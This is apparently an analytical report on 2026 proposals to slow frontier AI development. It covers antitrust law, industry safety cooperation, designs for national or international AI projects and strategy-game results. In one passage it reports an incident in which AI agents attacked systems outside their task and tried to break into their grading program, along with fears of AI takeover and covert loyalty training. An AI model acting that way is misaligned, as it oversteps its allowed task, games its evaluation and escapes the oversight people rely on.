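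Companies can also learn from a rival's product through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

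As a rough estimate, suppose a new training method is useful for 12 months before a better one replaces it. Rivals that match it after four months can use it for two thirds of its useful life, and rivals that need eight months can use it for one third. These figures overstate how much rivals gain from the original developer's work, because they do part of the work themselves and might have found the method anyway. If that accounts for a quarter of their gain, the estimates fall to 50 and 25 percent.

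With a useful life of 12 months and a lag of only three months, the same calculation gives about 56 percent. The plausible range therefore includes the point where the model's prediction reverses, so an agreement on research budgets could slow progress or speed it up. General ideas probably leak faster than the details of data and engineering, which papers often omit.

By this calculation, pooling all findings could speed up capability research considerably if developers still keep half or more of them to themselves. Permission for rivals to discuss safety would therefore need to exclude training methods that mainly make models more capable.

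### What safety cooperation already exists

Developers were already cooperating on safety before anyone proposed a slowdown. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that funds safety research. Members also share some information about risks through the forum, though Felstead notes that the public knows very little about how this sharing works.

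In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it would have liked to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer many factual questions when they were unsure, which avoided errors but made them less useful. A second company can find such problems because its staff choose different tests.

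The two companies tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of competition law. Commercial secrecy is at least as likely a reason. Testing before release would be more useful, because a developer could still fix any faults or hold the model back, but it would also show a rival what was coming.

### The attempt to slow down in autumn 2026

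In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful models be regulated like aircraft, with mandatory outside tests and government power to block unsafe releases. He was not yet asking for slower development. Anthropic's research institute went further that month, saying it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

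Amodei called for a slower pace over the weekend of 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and progress had been much faster as a result since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

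He proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic would do so immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

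The second step raised an antitrust problem, so Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver. Constantin explains that governments would only have to permit the companies' discussions, not take part in them.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

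President Trump refused to support a slowdown. In his view, whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Congress was divided. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

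In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want damages and a court order to stop the agreement. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that the companies made the agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

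The companies have some obvious defences. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and since 1961 American courts have generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Lehane's remark is harder to defend because it concerned work the companies were already doing together, although joint work on safety need not include any limit on speed.

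On 29 September, the six companies signed the White House's alternative, an accord on "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls and independent audits, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

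Outside evaluation was the part of Amodei's plan that moved fastest. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which it can ask to remove confidential information or delay publication. These arrangements resemble bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank, but AI evaluators lack the examiners' legal powers and depend on the company's continued consent.

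Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could make a later agreement on pace easier to trust, but evaluators don't slow AI development themselves. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would slow it, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His company's institute had been more open to a pause in June.

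### Why an agreement on pace may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering the justifications. Agreements to fix prices or limit output fall into this category because they almost always harm customers.

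A promise by rivals to develop or release fewer AI models looks a lot like a limit on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. Developers would need firm commitments, notices to each other, inspections and penalties for breaking the deal, all of which would help prove that an agreement existed.

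| Arrangement | Legal risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test can still stop another's work |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
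| A law requires every developer to pause | Very low, because the developers are obeying the law |

AI companies that agree to limit competition may not be able to use safety as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. A judge might treat a possible global catastrophe differently, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to test this.

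Plaintiffs who successfully sue companies over an illegal agreement can recover three times their losses. If an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, they would lose $300 million and the companies would owe $900 million. State governments can also sue, whatever the federal authorities decide.

Much other safety work carries less antitrust risk. Developers can usually share test methods, report dangerous incidents to each other and write technical standards, as long as they don't do so to restrict competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. A 2015 cybersecurity law created a separate exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Miller concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety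 Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Altman and Amodei may therefore both have been right about the law. OpenAI didn't need an exemption to test models with its rivals, but an agreement on how fast to improve them would probably need one, unless a court was very lenient.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department shares responsibility for federal competition law with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they began a public inquiry into replacing them. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued in a comment to the inquiry that officials should ask whether a collaboration harms consumers, for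 example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint safety testing would meet that standard much more easily than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November preferred new guidance to an antitrust exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One feared that a law passed by Congress would soon be out of date, whereas officials can easily change or withdraw guidance. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition. The Chamber chose the experts and did not disclose their names or number, so their answers are useful for the arguments they contain but do not show how common these views are among antitrust experts.

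Companies can learn from guidance what federal officials will tolerate, but it doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Judges might give the guidance some weight, but only after the companies had spent time and money in court. An exemption passed by Congress could block such lawsuits from the start.

Even then, an exemption would allow companies to agree but not require them to. A developer that preferred to race could refuse to sign, and the others would still have to detect and punish cheating. An American exemption would not protect them abroad either. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. If they judge wrongly, they can be fined, as the German car makers were.

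### Would a waiver protect the leading companies?

Many critics suspect that the companies want an exemption from competition law for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes a request for a broad exemption, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. FTC head Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and this exemption.

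Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting an industry regulate itself.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading developer depends on what it limits. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of the next. If both agree to work at half speed, the second will need eight months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. If they instead agree not to go beyond that level for a year, the second catches up after four months and competes on equal terms for the other eight. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress is closer to the first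 case, and he presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A ceiling on capability would reduce this problem, but the leader would have less reason to agree to it. The ceiling would also be less of an obstacle to a newcomer with a different and safer approach, provided the rules let the newcomer show that its system should be allowed to exceed it. The American patent pools of the 1930s are an example of the harm that can result when rules lack such openings.

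The companies' self-interest doesn't prove them wrong. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone because slowing down alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. Amodei's request would have looked the same whether he wanted to reduce the danger, protect Anthropic's lead or do both, so the terms of an exemption matter more than the motives behind it.

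Felstead, who supports legal protection for safety work, also opposes a general exemption. He suggests permitting limits on output only when developers can link them to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and only through a process that is public, temporary and open to review. The rules could also bar any discussion of prices or customers and give smaller developers a place in the talks.

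Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at defined levels of danger. This would also answer Karpf's objection, because elected officials would set the limits instead of the companies. But Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, and officials who write one would still need technical advice from the companies it restricts.

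## Proposals for a single or joint AI project

A government that can order separate companies to slow down could also take over their work or share it with other governments. The evidence on such projects is expert judgement, drawn from written scenario analysis, interviews with specialists, and strategy exercises in which people play governments and companies. Analysts can use these methods to identify how a plan might fail and what it would need to include, but they can't establish how often it would fail because they have no results to check their guesses against. Many of the analysts also belong to one small research community, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

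### The main designs

The simplest design is a national project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government might not have to buy any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of scarce goods and make companies accept defence contracts. If the project took all the most advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. The president might need approval from Congress or the courts to do this.

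*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block any outside training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the level at which an American executive order of the same year required companies to report a run. Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build systems that match existing ones and that they could prove safe, and only then make them more capable. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new ideas. *Taking control* (2023) supports the plan and argues that a worldwide cap on computing power would mean MAGIC didn't have to race.

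Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would accept such a treaty. They admit that a variety of research groups would probably advance safety faster than one closed facility. They also propose vetting MAGIC's findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states, because a method that makes a small model more capable could make a huge one dangerous. MAGIC would therefore lose some of the benefit of pooling research.

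CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a looser arrangement. Its member states share the cost of equipment that none of them would buy alone, and they publish the results. A CERN for AI could give safety researchers far more computing power, but it would leave private companies free to race. It would also have to compete with wealthy companies for chips and staff, while CERN has little competition because few others want to pay for a giant collider. The European Future AI Initiative will face this competition when it opens.

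*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, recommends a less familiar precedent. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Each member's share of the vote depended on its use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least some European support. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and had other firms compete to build the satellites. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969.

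Intelsat's founders had agreed to renegotiate the terms later, and in 1973 the United States accepted a 40 percent cap on its votes and the gradual loss of COMSAT's role. This concession may be the hardest part of Intelsat to repeat with AI. Satellites did not give the United States the means to ignore its partners, but a government in charge of AI far beyond human ability might see no reason to give up control. Intelsat also offers little evidence about safety, because a failed satellite endangered almost nobody.

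Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a draft treaty based on the precedent. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member. Members would need permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and would keep half of its computing power outside the United States. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

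Under the proposal's voting rules, ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have with 52 percent of the shares. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares, but these would carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or just over two thirds of the votes. The founders' consent would then be the only check on it, but that rule appears only in the proposal's summary and not in the draft treaty. The proposal's author has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce controllable AI.

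*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) defends an improved version of the present system. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that influential people everywhere would then lose money if the government broke that promise, and that foreign rivals with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against it.

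He adds that an American national project would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people. Share ownership is also extremely unequal, but he calculates that an American project would be more unequal even if every American had an equal stake in it. On a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), he puts world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and the American project at 0.96. However, the government's promise would be hardest to keep when a company was close to AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that a government would step in at that point and hastily set up its own project.

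| Design | Owner | Who may join | What stays outside | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Its own staff and contractors | Little or no frontier work | The head of government, and a safety board if the law creates one |
| MAGIC | Member states | Any state that signs the treaty | Systems below a low computing limit | MAGIC itself, which must stop if it can't prove safety |
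| CERN-like laboratory | Member states | States that share the cost | Private frontier development | Member states, but only in their own laboratory |
| Intelsat-like body | Member states and investors | Nine founders, then other states and companies | Systems below a higher computing limit | A majority of votes, or any founder with access to the switches |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Anyone who can buy shares | Rival companies, in some versions | The company or its host government |

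### One Western project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compare merging all Western developers with having several regulated ones. They expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other and good regulation could restrain separate companies. Separate companies also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

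Merging AI projects into one would probably make it harder to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get help from the intelligence services. But it would also attract stronger and earlier attacks, because a thief would gain more by breaking in. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep dangerous models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

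Their greatest concern is concentration of power. Without competitors, fewer outside experts could recognise and expose abuses. The project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so its leaders could keep those abilities to themselves. It would also work closely with the government, which removes another independent centre of power. Someone inside could secretly train the AI to be loyal to a small group, and few outsiders could detect it. Forethought goes further, arguing that if AGI quickly led to much more powerful AI, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government.

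The project could limit its own power by letting private companies adapt its models and sell them to the public. But competing developers have to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly would do so only while its policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring such limits. They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stress that they could easily be wrong. They also think that the quality of an arrangement matters more than the number of projects in it.

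Critics have replied that several projects mean several chances of a fatal error. If each of four projects had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 19 percent. A merger would reduce the danger only if the single project's risk stayed below 19 percent. Careful managers with time to spare might well keep it below that level, but bad leadership or fear of China could push it higher. The advantage of merging also shrinks if all four projects are likely to share the same faults.

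Another objection is that the verdict depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Suppose that a merger reduces this chance by a fifth but adds five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship if people stay in control. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10 percent, the merger lowers it by two points and raises the overall risk of dictatorship by more than four. If it starts at 50 percent, the merger lowers it by ten points and raises the risk of dictatorship by three. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the merger in the first case and support it in the second.

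Critics also disagree about how fast a merged project would advance. Some expect bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas to slow it considerably, and they see this as its main benefit. Others worry about who would lead it. If a reckless appointee ran the only project, nobody else could compensate for the mistakes, whereas a reckless private company would be one danger among several.

### Seven safety features and the failures they address

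Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse lists seven features that would make a project merging US AI developers less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should pursue one.

| Feature | How it would work | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at fixed times, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a listed danger appears | Warnings never reach the leaders |
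| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Work continues during an emergency |
| Board with legal authority | Experts must approve larger training runs and new uses of a model inside the project | Managers put the deadline first |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team examines the safety work, and another estimates the remaining danger | Safety staff judge their own work |
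| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the project track rivals and prepare for crises | Leaders exaggerate a rival's progress or stumble into war |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that other countries obey a limit | Nobody trusts a rival's promise to stop |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may speed up AI research | Human reviewers fall behind |

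Several of these features correspond closely to what went wrong with the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could object to the launch but not stop it. Under the proposed rules, a junior employee could halt a training run at once, and if the concern was credible, the decision to resume would go to the board within hours. For the riskiest steps, the staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, two members with doubts could block the step.

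The CRITIC message system, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, is a precedent for passing on urgent warnings. In its first year, the time an urgent report took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast channel helps only if people recognise the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that researchers can't yet make a complete case for the safety of systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules strictly would have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

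The limit on automated research would slow the project further. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people would need to do at least 30 times as much checking each day to keep up. The project would therefore have to hold its AI systems back or trust them to check each other.

The features guard against accidents much better than against abuse by the project's own leaders. The board would decide whether a system was safe to build or use inside the project, but not what the government should do with it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an emergency plan for responding to an internal coup, but otherwise leaves concentration of power for others to study. The president or Congress could also weaken the rules under pressure, especially if a foreign rival seemed about to catch up.

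### The race with China

Merging American developers could either widen the country's lead over China or speed up both countries. Suppose the leading American developer would reach a milestone in 30 months and its Chinese rival in 36. If pooling chips made the Americans 20 percent faster, they would reach it in 25 months, and their lead would grow from six months to 11. They could spend some of those months on safety. But if China merged its own developers and gained the same speedup, it would reach the milestone in 30 months, and the American lead would shrink to five. Both countries would also have less time for safety research.

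Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably respond to a merger and that racing would intensify. They add that, less directly, China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, and American politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause. Hadshar and Davidson could be wrong if China lacks the chips to go much faster, in which case a merger would give the United States more room for caution.

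*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to build AI far beyond human ability. If so, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. The paper lists three dangers of such a race: the rival could win, fear of a sudden shift in power could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. A larger lead makes the rival less likely to win, but it could make war more likely because the country that is behind has more reason to attack before it is too late.

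The exchanges between the two governments in 2026 affect some of these dangers more than others. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. By 2 October, Donald Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After he and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

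An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which would make war less likely. But both countries can keep people in control of weapons and still race to build more capable systems. Neither has publicly accepted inspections or a limit on training, or said what it would do with a decisive lead. Each government would also choose what to report, so the channel would not show whether a rival had really stopped. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's models, suspicious rivals need reliable information about whether the other has stopped.

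A coalition could make losing the race less frightening for countries outside it. Forethought's draft treaty reserves 10 percent of the project's shares for countries that neither train forbidden models nor attack members. Those countries could also buy access to some of the project's AI, and members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. That promise would be hard to enforce against a coalition with overwhelming power. Splitting the model weights among the founders, so that none could use them alone, would protect the founders from each other but give China little protection from all of them acting together.

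### What happened in strategy exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play the United States, China and two large technology companies. Each round, a team chooses two political actions and divides its research effort, and can keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

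No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Teams usually formed an American and a Chinese bloc, and in quite a few games the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team with large research resources secretly broke it.

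Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes were most likely when governments took over their companies and also had an international agreement, though this happened in only a few games. In this setting, a domestic merger seems to make an international agreement easier to carry out, but it can't replace one. The Chinese team found it easier to take control of its company than the American team did, and players generally portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States.

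These results are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. The facilitators designed the game partly to raise awareness of AI risks, and built it so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. They also decided how actions turned out, and filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, which makes their portrayal of Chinese leaders especially doubtful. The players also knew that the game was about to end and that a disaster would not harm them, so they had much less reason to wait than a real company would.

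The attacks by the losing bloc are more informative, because real governments could share the fear behind them. A government that expects its rival to gain complete control may see little to lose by attacking, even if the rival's AI is perfectly safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome would often require an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic governments survive, whoever finishes first. Each side would also need a way to check that the other's AI systems were built to respect the agreement, so both would have to share some of their most sensitive technology. In the games, teams that left these negotiations until the final rounds usually failed to reach terms that both governments could accept.
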